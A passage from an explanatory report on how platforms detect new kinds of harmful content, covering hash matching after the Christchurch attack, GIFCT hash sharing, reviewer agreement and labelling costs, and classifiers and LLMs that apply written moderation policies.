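Engineers can adjust how much two hashes may differ and still count as a match. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated videos. If a platform receives N uploads, compares each with H hashes, and any unrelated pair matches with probability p, the expected number of false matches is roughly N × H × p. In a hypothetical case with a billion uploads a day, 800 hashes, and a 1 in 100 billion chance that an unrelated pair matches, that is eight false matches a day, or 800 if a looser limit makes them a hundred times as likely. Real errors are less evenly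 spread, since a plain dark frame resembles frames in many other videos.

Facebook instead found the versions one at a time and hashed each one, more than 800 in total. The first copies of a version get through, but once staff have found one, the system can block the rest. Each version had nearly 1,900 known uploads on average, so a new hash could block many copies, though a few versions probably accounted for most of them. Rosen contrasts this with ISIS propaganda, where matching had worked well. A small circle of followers shared it and television channels did not rebroadcast it, so fewer versions existed.

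The company also tried matching the soundtrack, which often stays the same when the picture changes. This method can also flag unrelated videos. For her study, Squire used commercial software that searches more than 20 platforms for copies of a video or its sound. Because the gunman had played music during much of the attack, the software returned over 50,000 unrelated videos that used the same songs. She removed these by hand or by filter, leaving at least 15,000 real copies and adaptations from all three attacks together. A platform that had automatically blocked every match would have blocked about three unrelated videos for each real one. Matching only the parts without music would presumably have avoided most of these errors.

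Facebook deliberately accepted another drawback by banning the video even when people shared it to raise awareness or a news report showed only a segment. A hash doesn't show why someone posted a video, so Facebook could block copies automatically only because the ban had no exceptions. Rosen acknowledges that some people posted the video to denounce the violence, but he does not say how many of the 1.5 million copies came from them or from journalists.

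In a later case, Facebook kept the exceptions. After a man streamed a bomb threat for hours in August 2021, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was removing copies unless they were posted to condemn the incident, discuss it neutrally or provide neutral news coverage. That rule protects more legitimate posts, but matching alone can't apply it, so a person or another system has to judge the context of each copy.

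### How Facebook got training data for a rare event

Facebook could not wait for more attacks to supply examples. According to the June 2019 document, which former employee Frances Haugen disclosed, it instead gathered police and body-camera footage, military videos, simulations and videos of recreational shooting, with help from its law enforcement partners. Much of this presumably shows a gun from the viewpoint of the person holding it, as the Christchurch video did.

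Before the Christchurch attack, Facebook's systems could detect a violation only after five minutes of broadcast. With the new training data, they could flag a streamed shooting in about 12 seconds. The document is dated 104 days after the attack, so the work seems to have taken no longer than that. That is quick for an event with so few real examples, but far too slow to help with the Christchurch video.

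The system took twelve seconds when it worked. Gizmodo doesn't say how many shootings it missed or how many harmless videos it flagged, but reports that in the previous year it failed to flag two broadcasts, one that captured the killing of a retired police officer and one in which a man streamed the shooting of his girlfriend. The system may have missed them because they looked different from the footage in the new training set.

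### Other emergency measures and whom they wrongly block

Staff can write a temporary keyword rule in minutes. The rule does little harm if the abuse uses a coined word such as "caravandals", which hardly anyone uses innocently. It will still catch people who quote the word to criticise it. Blocking "the caravan" would also have removed news and ordinary political debate. Squire found remixes of the attack footage with titles such as "Meme war at Christchurch". Blocking the city's name would catch those, but also memorial notices and much of what residents post about their home. The harm is smaller if the rule only sends posts to reviewers and expires after a few days.

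Platforms can also restrict who may broadcast live. Before the Christchurch attack, Facebook barred people from Live only for breaking a rule during a live broadcast. It then introduced a "one-strike" policy, under which anyone caught posting especially serious violations, including terrorist content, loses access to Live for 30 days. The policy affects very few users, and its main harm is to those penalised by mistake, who lose a month of legitimate broadcasts. It also cannot stop an attacker who has no previous violations.

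Rosen rejected a delay on all live video because Facebook had too many broadcasts for it to help, and because it would also hold up user reports and calls to the emergency services. His argument was strong when detection took five minutes, since a short delay would have ended before the software detected anything, but it is weaker against a detector that needs 12 seconds. In principle, a 20-second delay would then let software stop some attacks before anyone saw them. But it would also cut off harmless broadcasts before anyone could see that the detector was wrong, and with millions of broadcasts a day, even a low error rate would affect many people.

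For ordinary posts, a platform can limit forwarding or leave doubtful items out of recommendations until someone has checked them. An innocent post then stays online but loses part of its audience for a few hours. That loss is still considerable for breaking news, because most people want to read it in those hours.

Priority review does not remove anything by itself. In a statement after the attack, Facebook described a tool that scores posts for support of terrorism and puts the highest-scoring ones at the front of the queue. The company said this significantly reduced how long reported terrorist content stayed up. New abuse would go to the back of that queue, so staff have to rank posts by something else, such as how fast they are spreading or how many people have reported them. After Christchurch, Facebook let users report violence or terrorism in a live video with one click and added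 an internal "Terrorism" tag to track these reports. Moving one post up the queue makes other posts wait longer, and this can leave another victim's report unanswered.

### Sharing hashes between companies

A video that one company has blocked can still reach another that has never seen it. Facebook shared its 800 or so Christchurch versions through the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). A company that receives a hash early can block a version the first time someone tries to upload it, without first finding a copy itself.

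Members improvised much of this in 2019. GIFCT then based a formal procedure on that response and revised it in 2025, as GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* explains. The procedure now has a category for attacks where the perpetrator or an accomplice produced video or other content. GIFCT's operating board must approve using this category. GIFCT then alerts all its members and the government concerned, and members can add hashes of the attacker's material to the database.

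GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 activations of the framework in 2025 and 28 in 2026 up to 10 November. Ten of the 28 were in the category for attackers' own content. The rise may partly reflect the new categories, some of which only involve sharing information.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company hashes a news report by accident, all the others may block it. The forum reduces this risk by requiring approval first and by letting each member apply its own policies to a match. A company can keep an exception for journalism if it has the reviewers to apply it.

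Not every platform uses the available hashes well. GIFCT announced in 2022 that its database covered the attacks in Squire's study. Two years later, she still found unedited copies on X and concluded that X either had not adopted the technology or had set it up incorrectly.

### Attack videos since Christchurch

In May 2022, a gunman broadcast a shooting in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch, a live video site. Twitch ended the stream within two minutes of the first shots, whereas Facebook had missed all 17 minutes of a live-streamed shooting in 2019. Twitch's head of trust and safety credited a round-the-clock system for urgent reports but declined to say how the company had reacted so fast. According to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), the audience peaked at 22. At least one viewer had saved a copy, and within hours long clips were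 circulating elsewhere. Early removal shortens the video and reduces the number of people who can copy it, but a single copy can still spread widely.

On 18 May 2026, two teenagers who had described themselves as "sons" of the Christchurch gunman killed three men at the Islamic Center of San Diego. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that they streamed the attack to at least three people on a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One viewer apparently pointed a second phone at the call so that someone on Discord, a chat service, could watch and record it. Another urged them to have someone call the police, but it's unclear whether anyone did. A recording later spread on gore sites. ABC News' *Girl who allegedly recorded livestream of San Diego Islamic Center shooting* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged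 a 17-year-old girl with murder, partly for allegedly spreading the stream. Her lawyer says she is innocent.

A detector like the one Facebook built after Christchurch could not have found this stream, because the attackers did not broadcast it on a public platform. Their earlier public posts did offer a chance to notice them. GNET, an extremism research network funded by GIFCT, examined the attackers' accounts on TikTok and SoundCloud. Both platforms ban the promotion of violent extremism, but the accounts came down only after the attack.

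The companies' shared response was more orderly than in 2019. GIFCT activated its procedure the morning after the attack and kept it open for 46 hours. In that time, members added about 110 visually distinct items to the database, according to GIFCT (2026). The numbers were lower for a school attack in Rome and an attack in Bistrița, Romania, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) for each event.

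| Attack | Shared response | Visually distinct items shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Before the formal procedure | More than 800 |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | About 110 |
| Rome, September 2026 | 23 hours | About 42 |
| Bistrița, October 2026 | 28 hours | 3 |

The lower numbers in 2026 could mean that companies now stop a video before many people have altered it. They could equally mean that fewer people wanted to share these videos or that fewer broadcasters showed them. GIFCT's summaries count the items members shared but not the uploads they blocked or missed, so nobody can compare the share of uploads stopped in these attacks with the 80% that Facebook stopped in 2019.

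The speed of the shared response also varies. The Rome attacker streamed the attack in a closed Telegram group on 18 September, according to Bianchi (2026), in *Dall’Italia alle Filippine, le scuole nel mirino dell’estremismo nichilista violento*. GIFCT activated its procedure three days later, on 21 September. The companies may have been slow to notice, or the video may not have begun to spread more widely until then.

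A shared database helps less when companies disagree about what to remove. In September 2025 a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk at a public event, and people in the crowd filmed it. GIFCT issued an advisory to its members, but its category for sharing attackers' videos doesn't cover footage by bystanders. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, told parliament that close-range clips appeared without warning in Australian children's feeds. It had a classification board assess the footage, then sent removal notices to some companies that had not complied. Hash matching could have found many of the copies on the first day, but each company first had to decide whether its rules allowed the footage, and for which users.

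## Writing the rule and collecting the first labelled examples

After staff notice a new kind of abuse, the policy team has to write a rule before anyone can label examples of it. Reviewers then have to learn the rule and apply it consistently. As they work, they find cases the policy team overlooked, and the team may have to revise the rule, which means redoing some of the labelling.

### What the rule has to settle

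Sometimes an existing rule covers the new abuse. When people began to post false cures for COVID-19, Facebook already had a policy of removing content that could lead to imminent physical harm. According to Halevy and colleagues, the company updated its guidance to make clear to reviewers that the policy applied to these posts.

A new rule takes longer to write, mostly because of its exceptions. Halevy and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bloody body, which Facebook would probably remove unless it shows a birth. Policy writers who ban a new slur have to decide how to treat journalists who quote it and members of the targeted group who use it about themselves.

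At TikTok, the written guidelines for labelling one kind of content often run to tens of thousands of words, according to *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The guideline on sexually suggestive videos has 17 parts. Its definition of how much cleavage counts as exposure is 26 words long, and the expanded version for doubtful cases is nearly 1,000.

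Moderators have to memorise rules like these and apply them within seconds, as Blackwell (2025) points out in *Content Moderation Futures*. From workshops with 33 people who work in the field, she concluded that rules meant for the whole world come out vague and centred on the West. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model that applies written policies, gives "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a vague rule. The rule doesn't define "offensive", so a model falls back on general cultural associations, and a human reviewer would have to do much the same.

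A simple way to test a draft rule is to have two people label the same posts separately. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes this for a research dataset of posts from the social network Bluesky. The two annotators disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, refining the guidelines along the way, and a third person decided the other 10. Even with the refined guidelines, the annotators disagreed on 163 of the posts in a subset that Bluesky had moderated, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

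Software can speed up this test. *CoPE* used an AI system to label the same items under two wordings of a policy, and the researchers read only the items whose labels differed. Each mismatch pointed to a place where the wording changed the outcome. But if both wordings leave out the same exception, the labels will match and nobody will read the affected items.

### How much reviewers disagree

When violations are rare, two reviewers can agree on most posts and still often disagree about which ones are violations. Suppose each marks 10% of posts as violations and they give the same answer on 90% of all posts. Then both mark the same 5% of posts, and each marks another 5% that the other passes. Each reviewer therefore passes half of the posts that the other marks as violations.

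Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which gives a kappa of 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Real values are often in this region. *Venire* (2024), a paper on a tool for community moderators, cites a study in which moderators disagreed on 23% of comments, with a kappa of 0.46 using a version of the measure for larger groups. Another study found disagreement on 13%. Crowd workers can agree even less. Those who labelled 11,997 texts for *LionGuard* (2024), a classifier of unsafe content in Singapore, fully agreed on whether a text was unsafe only 52.9% of the time. Some of the variation depends on who does the labelling.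 *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found that the demographics of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk measurably affected the labels they chose.

Even trained raters make errors. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments that trained raters had labelled. They doubted the label on 0–2% of the comments marked as violations, depending on the policy, and on 8% of those marked as harmless. The researchers were not trained raters themselves, so some of their doubts may be wrong.

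Pinterest treats low agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the reviewers' training has failed, and it then checks both (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). The company also compares reviewers' answers with a reference set labelled by specialists. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they have probably all misread the rule in the same way, so more votes on each item would not help.

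The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu used strict checks when labelling a dataset of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 expert moderators labelled the posts in five rounds. In each round, other reviewers checked a random 10% without seeing the original labels, and the moderators had to label again unless agreement exceeded 95%.

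For its more subjective rules, TikTok has two annotators label each video, and a third decides if they disagree. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three non-expert reviewers had 4.0 percentage points higher recall and 2.5 points higher precision than a single reviewer. The gain is modest for three times the work, probably because people who read the same unclear wording tend to make the same mistake.

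### How long 3,000 expert labels take

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process, based on Liu, Lu and colleagues' experience at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard. They then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, but these often need several rounds of review and correction, each adding several weeks.

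The table shows an example schedule for 3,000 labels, based on this account. The paper gives only rough ranges, so the exact numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy staff label the first examples | 300 labels | 1 |
| Expert reviewers learn the policy | Two months | 8 |
| Reviewers label the rest | 2,700 labels at 300 a week | 9 |
| Reviewers correct the labels | Two rounds of three weeks | 6 |
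| Total | 3,000 labels | 24 |

That is about five and a half months, consistent with the "several months" that Liu and colleagues give for going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand. They say labelling costs also rise at least tenfold. The platform needs more labels to test the finished detector.

It's unclear whether the few hundred labels a week come from each reviewer or from the whole team. The table is based on the whole team producing them. If each reviewer produces 300 a week, ten reviewers could label the remaining 2,700 posts in about a week, but the total would still be 16 weeks, because hiring more people doesn't shorten the training or the rounds of correction.

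Large platforms gave Winder and colleagues an estimate of days, which is much shorter because it starts when people are ready to label. In this example, ten reviewers who already knew the policy would need eight weeks, or two weeks if the platform used their first answers without correction. Most of the difference therefore comes from training and from how accurate the labels have to be. If a campaign lasts six weeks, a platform may do better with rough labels in the second week than with excellent ones in the eighth.

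### Finding examples of something rare

The schedule also assumes that reviewers already have posts likely to contain the new abuse. If one post in 10,000 contains it, they have to review about a million random posts to find 100 examples. At a minute each, that takes roughly 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. A minute is realistic for video, since TikTok's annotators need between 35 and 80 seconds per label.

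For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people labelling each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At those rates, 540,000 random tweets would contain about 1,570 hateful ones, including only 135 violent ones, and labelling them all this way would take 1.6 million judgements. A variant that appeared last week would usually be even rarer than violent hate speech, which is a long-established category.

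Reviewers therefore search for likely examples, which can include posts containing a known code word, posts whose embeddings lie close to a confirmed example, or other posts by the same accounts. If one candidate in ten is a violation, 1,000 reviews yield 100 examples in under 17 hours, a thousandth of the time that random sampling takes.

The examples then resemble whatever the reviewers searched for. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, illustrate this with news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful search term, and articles that use the more precise-looking "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject. Someone who searched for "caravandals" would similarly miss attacks on migrants that don't contain the word.

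If all the harmless examples come from a random sample, almost none of them will contain "caravandals". The classifier can then separate abusive examples from harmless ones by that word alone, and it will flag a newspaper that quotes the word. The 900 candidates that reviewers rejected contain the word but break no rule, so engineers should keep them as harmless examples.

### Letting the classifier choose what to label next

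Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning, in which the classifier chooses the posts that people label next, corrects the bias of a targeted search. They looked for hate speech against religious groups in a set of social media comments, 1.34% of which contained it. They started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. Over ten rounds, each method chose 1,000 more comments to label.

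The starting set contained no hate speech against Jews, Christians or other non-Muslim groups. When comments were chosen for labelling at random, the final classifier caught 17% of such speech. When the classifier chose the comments it was least certain about, which is the usual method, it caught only 2%. It had learned to recognise hatred of Muslims but was wrongly confident that attacks on other groups were harmless, so it seldom selected them for labelling.

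A method called discriminative active learning did far better, catching 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that look least like anything already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 were about groups missing from the starting set. But precision was below 20% for every method, so none of the resulting classifiers could have removed posts unaided.

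The bias matters less when the categories are easy to tell apart. In a second test, on news articles, the starting set covered world news but no sport, and every active learning method eventually caught 86–91% of the sports articles. New abuse in coded language is probably closer to the hate speech task. It is also likely to be far rarer than 1.34%, and *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that under extreme rarity the usual methods may use up the whole labelling budget before finding one example.

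Another option is to sample at random but give high-scoring posts a better chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often users see violations. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Because Pinterest knows each item's chance of selection, it can weight the results to remove the bias from its estimates. But a post that scores 0.01 is 99 times less likely to enter the sample than an equally popular post that scores 0.99, and weighting can't supply the missing examples of abuse that the existing classifiers score low.

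### Labels from simple rules and from invented posts

Programmatic labelling replaces individual judgements with several crude rules, each of which is often wrong. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 of 100 million posts belong to a new fraud. One rule looks for a phrase that occurs in 50% of the fraudulent posts and 0.1% of the others. Another looks for accounts less than a week old, which wrote 60% of the fraudulent posts and 3% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group, about 3,000 fraudulent posts and 3,000 harmless ones match both rules.

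Suppose two rules match about 3,000 fraudulent posts and 3,000 harmless ones, so half of the posts they label as fraud are labelled wrongly. Engineers then add a third rule, for a type of link found in 40% of the matched fraudulent posts and 2% of the matched harmless ones. About 1,200 fraudulent posts and 60 harmless ones match all three rules, so 95% of the labels are right. Software can produce these labels in minutes, but they cover only 12% of the fraud, and a classifier trained on them may learn little more than the rules.

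The calculation also fails if the signs are not independent. If a popular singer uses the phrase and thousands of fans open accounts to repeat it, harmless posts will match both rules far more often than you would expect from the separate rates. Checking a few hundred matches by hand would reveal the problem.

Engineers can also make up examples. They might ask an LLM to rewrite 50 real posts in different words and with different targets, and to write harmless posts that use the same vocabulary. Facebook gathered simulated footage after the Christchurch attack for the same purpose.

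Five thousand posts that an LLM generates from 50 originals may contain only the ideas in those 50, and offenders will think of others. LLM text also tends to be tidier than what people write. If all the violations in the training set come from an LLM and all the harmless posts come from users, the classifier may learn to recognise LLM writing instead of abuse. Having the LLM write harmless examples too makes this less likely, but only a test on real violations can show whether the classifier works.

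### Labels from large language models

An LLM can also label real posts. Pinterest used to have people label the samples for its prevalence estimates. According to Dobi and colleagues, an LLM does this about 15 times faster and at less than a tenth of the cost, and the system processes more than a million items a day. At that rate, it could process the million random posts in the rarity example within a day.

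People would need to check the LLM's labels. Suppose it recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand. In a million posts containing 100 violations, it flags 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only 8% of its positive labels are right. If a classifier were trained directly on those labels, most of its examples of violations would be harmless posts. But people could check all 1,090 flagged posts in about 18 hours and confirm the 90 violations. That is about as efficient as the targeted search, and nobody has to guess a code word. Reviewers would not see the 10 violations that the LLM missed, which might be the most unusual ones.

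A recall of 90% is optimistic for a difficult rule. Chen and colleagues gave TikTok's model the guideline on sexually suggestive videos in a single prompt, and it found only 22% of the violations. Recall rose to 47% when they split the guideline into separate questions, and to 65% when they added 96 examples chosen by experts. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, found 40%. An LLM can work without thousands of labels, but someone first had to find the 96 examples that improved recall on this task.

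TikTok uses its model's label without human review only when the model's confidence is very high, and sends the other videos to people. This reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, with the same quality as purely human labelling. These are familiar categories with settled guidelines, so the reduction could well be smaller for a new kind of abuse.

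Asking a second model to check the first helps less than asking a second person. TikTok found that an additional model often gives the same label, so a majority vote among models adds little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* also found that LLMs agree with each other more than human annotators do. This agreement is useful only when the shared label is right. In *LionGuard*, LLM labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time on texts where the human annotators were unanimous and the models were too. Platforms most need a dependable answer on contested texts, but those had no agreed human label to compare the models with.

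In Pinterest's tests on a reference set for adult content, GPT-5 with one prompt caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single non-expert reviewer, but it also wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless items. Specialists had deliberately filled the set with difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary posts would be much lower. With another prompt, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about as many harmless items as the reviewer, but it caught 10.3 points fewer of the violations.

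Classifiers trained on labels from LLMs can still work well. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a project in which several LLMs voted on 48,330 labels for bias in news media. Classifiers trained only on those labels performed about as well as ones trained on expert labels, and better than the LLMs that produced the labels. This may be because scattered errors tend to cancel out in training. But if all the LLMs misread a new slur in the same way, the classifier would learn the misreading.

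### When a policy change makes old labels wrong

Some labels may no longer match a platform's rule by the time it finishes collecting them. TikTok often updates its annotation guidelines monthly, and annotators have to retrain after each update before they can produce new labels. At that rate, the guidelines in the 24-week illustration would change about five times between the first labels and the last.

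Lu and colleagues measured the effect of a revision that added exceptions to Xiaohongshu's policy. The revision changed the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts, or 20%, although the posts stayed the same. The average precision of a fine-tuned language model fell from 77% to 65%, and its recall from 77% to 66%.

One system finds the labelled posts most similar to a new post and predicts its label from theirs. After a policy change, the researchers updated the stored labels without changing the models, and precision fell only from 85% to 83%. This avoids retraining, but someone still has to decide what each affected label should now be.

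Rereading all 50,000 posts at a minute each would take about 830 hours, but reviewers can often skip most of them. For example, if a revision only adds exceptions, no permitted post can become a violation, so reviewers need to reread only the posts already labelled as violations. Pinterest has specialists relabel its reference set under the new policy, then compares the two sets of labels to see what has changed. It also records which version of the policy each label follows. Without that record, engineers could not tell the outdated labels from the current ones.

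Borrowed labels cause the same trouble. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a model that checks images, reports that some pictures labelled as sexual, violent or illegal in an existing dataset were acceptable under the model's own policy. A company that wants to save time by using another platform's labels first has to check that its rule and the other platform's forbid the same things.

### Languages with few labels

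A platform may have to repeat the search and the labelling for every language the abuse appears in. Models trained on many languages can apply some of what they learn in one language to another, but a new slur or coded joke often exists in only one language.

*AfriHate* (2025), a research collection of hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages, shows how uneven the supply of labelled examples can be. Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, has 2,251 examples of hate speech about politics and 573 about ethnicity, but none about gender or disability. Eight of the 15 languages have no examples about disability. Hausa has 32 examples about ethnicity, while Swahili has 2,799. These counts partly reflect how the researchers chose the tweets, and platforms may hold more examples. But a classifier trained only on the Tigrinya data would have no examples of attacks on women labelled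 as hate speech to learn from.

Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech detectors performed particularly badly on tweets in non-European languages. They also simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. The volume of Arabic tweets accounts for some of that difference. A shortage of labels is probably not the only cause of the weak detection. English has more training data than any other language, yet the detectors did worse in English than in several other European languages.

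Errors can also affect innocent users. Among the five largest language groups in Chen and colleagues' test, TikTok's labelling model wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% overall. In response, they chose expert examples from more of TikTok's regions, and they want a broader audit before the model labels a larger share of videos on its own.

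## Building a detector from few labels or none

A platform with 50 labelled examples of a new kind of abuse can start building a detector before it has thousands. Engineers can train most of the detector on cheaper data than expert labels, such as the output of crude rules, or they can give a large language model the written policy and use it to classify posts directly. These methods can greatly reduce the number of new labels a platform needs, but most of them still depend on labels collected earlier for another purpose.

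### Many rough labels and fewer good ones

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Facebook built to find abusive accounts and trained on more than 30 million rough labels and only 240,000 labels from human reviewers. The system scores accounts rather than posts, but engineers could combine labels for posts in the same way.

More than half of the rough labels came from simple rules, such as one that catches accounts sending friend requests too quickly. Others came from user reports, and about a tenth came from attacks that staff had already discovered. When Facebook notices a wave of scripted attacks, staff identify a "signature" that the accounts share and label every account that has it. Reviewers checked a random sample of the rough labels and found that 90–95% were right.

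The system describes each account with more than 20,000 numbers about the people, groups and devices connected to it, such as the average age of its friends. A neural network with that many inputs would need far more than 240,000 examples, so Facebook trains in two stages. Engineers first train the network on the rough labels to recognise fake, hacked, spamming and scamming accounts. In its last step before an answer, the network condenses the inputs into 32 numbers. Engineers then train a much simpler model on the human labels, using only those 32 numbers as inputs.

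Xu and colleagues tested the two-stage system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier security checks. At 95% precision, it caught 50% of the abusive accounts, while a network trained only on rough labels caught 22%. A conventional model, trained on the human labels and each account's own behaviour, could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, compared with about 4% of active accounts on Facebook. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, only about half of the accounts flagged at the same threshold on Facebook would be abusive. Reviewers found that at least 97% of the accounts the system flagged on Facebook were abusive, so Facebook probably uses a stricter threshold in practice. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8% of active accounts.

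Signatures are a fast way to label a new scripted attack, since one discovery can produce thousands of labels at once. They don't work for abuse from people who each invent their own insults. The examples labelled harmless are also unreliable. Facebook treated 260 million accounts as harmless because none of its systems had acted against them. If 4% of these were abusive, the training data contained about 10 million wrong labels, including accounts from any attack that nobody had noticed.

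The 240,000 human labels are few only compared with 30 million. Half of them, 120,000, were for abusive accounts. Facebook's reviewers label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, of which about 800 would be abusive, so collecting that many abusive examples from this sample alone would take five months.

### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

In December 2021 Meta announced Few-Shot Learner, a system that could start from a short description of a rule. It relies on entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "The cat is asleep on the sofa" entails "the cat is on the sofa". Engineers can turn moderation into an entailment problem by adding a sentence to a post and having the model judge whether the post entails it.

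Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) gives the example of a post that professes love for an ethnic group, adds "JK" (just kidding) and says they should all be "six feet underground". Engineers append "This is hate speech" to the post, and the model scores how likely the post is to entail that sentence. For a new rule, they can change the sentence and keep the same model, which is already fairly good at recognising entailment.

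Meta trained the system first on billions of general language examples, then on rule-breaking and borderline posts that it had labelled over the years, and finally on condensed policy descriptions. Engineers could use it in three ways. In zero-shot mode, they gave it only a policy description. In few-shot mode, they added fewer than 50 labelled examples without retraining the model. In what Meta called low-shot mode, they retrained it on a small number of examples.

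Machine Learning Times reported Facebook's statement that this cut the time needed to automate a new rule from about six months to about six weeks. If a type of abuse lasts 26 weeks, a detector that arrives after six weeks is available for 77% of that time, while one that arrives after six months comes only as the abuse ends. Even six weeks is too slow for a campaign that ends sooner than that.

Meta used Few-Shot Learner against posts likely to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?", and to improve a classifier for veiled threats, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?". The company said people saw less of this content in tests on Facebook and Instagram, but it published no precision, recall or error rates for these tasks. It also did not say how many labels each task needed. *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* credits a fall in hate speech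 to Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers and changes to the News Feed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new system contributed.

The research behind it has published results, but not on Meta's own content. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) tested the method with eight training examples on public datasets, including one of hateful tweets. Meta says the method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average. An earlier paper, *Universal Natural Language Processing with Limited Annotations* (2020), warns that results depend heavily on how researchers turn a category into a sentence. That is a serious weakness for moderation, because few rules fit into one sentence.

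The method did badly in an outside test. In *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried the published version on hateful and harmless tweets from 2020 to 2022, adding the sentence "This tweet contains hate speech". Its accuracy was between 49% and 54%, about the same as chance. Meta's own system was probably much better, since the company had trained it on years of labelled violations. If so, that earlier training is largely why Few-Shot Learner needed few new labels.

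### Large language models that apply a written rule

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers the boundary of a policy from labelled examples, without receiving the policy itself. An LLM can take the full policy and the post together as input, so the platform can change the policy by editing its text.

Vishwamitra and colleagues tested this approach on tweets about COVID-19, the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their system, HateGuard, starts with 10 to 20 tweets from the first month of each quarter. Software extracts new targets and insults from them, such as "antimaskers" and "maskhole", and adds these to a fixed set of questions. GPT-4 then works through the questions for each new tweet:

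- Does the tweet mention a person or an identity group?
- Does it contain a derogatory term?
- Does the author direct the term at that person or group?
- Does the term incite hate against them?

GPT-4 uses its answers to classify the tweet as hateful or not. The vocabulary grows as the system finds more tweets. In a test on mask-related hate, it began with one target and two terms, taken from ten tweets, and had 39 by the end of the early phase.

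The researchers compared HateGuard with two classifiers trained on older hate speech. After each quarter, they retrained both classifiers on that quarter's labelled tweets. The table shows recall for each quarter, combining results across 2020, 2021 and 2022.

| Quarter | New labels available to the two classifiers | HateGuard | BERT-base | Tweet-NLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | None | 94% | 34% | 23% |
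| April–June | One quarter | 93% | 71% | 77% |
| July–September | Two quarters | 93% | 79% | 80% |
| October–December | Three quarters | 92% | 80% | 80% |

Label delay greatly weakened the trained classifiers, which missed at least two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the first quarter, while HateGuard missed 6%. Most of the gap closed once the classifiers had one quarter of labels.

GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, because OpenAI released it in 2023 and its training text could have included discussion of these events. The questions were also very close to the researchers' instructions to the people who labelled the tweets, so GPT-4 had the right definition of hate from the start, while the classifiers had learned other definitions from older datasets. A platform that writes its own rule would have the same advantage, but it means the comparison measures more than the ability to recognise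 new words.

The new vocabulary may not have mattered much for recall. With a simpler prompt that left out the added terms and the sequence of questions, GPT-4 still caught 80–96% of the hateful tweets, depending on the topic. The terms and questions mainly prevented false alarms, since precision was only 69–82% with the simpler prompt, compared with 92–96% for HateGuard.

These precision figures come from a set in which 41% of tweets were hateful. HateGuard wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the rest. In Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets, only 0.29% were hateful. If HateGuard made errors at the same rate there, only about 7% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. It would probably do better, because most random tweets aren't about heated subjects, but a platform could not safely let it remove posts on this evidence.

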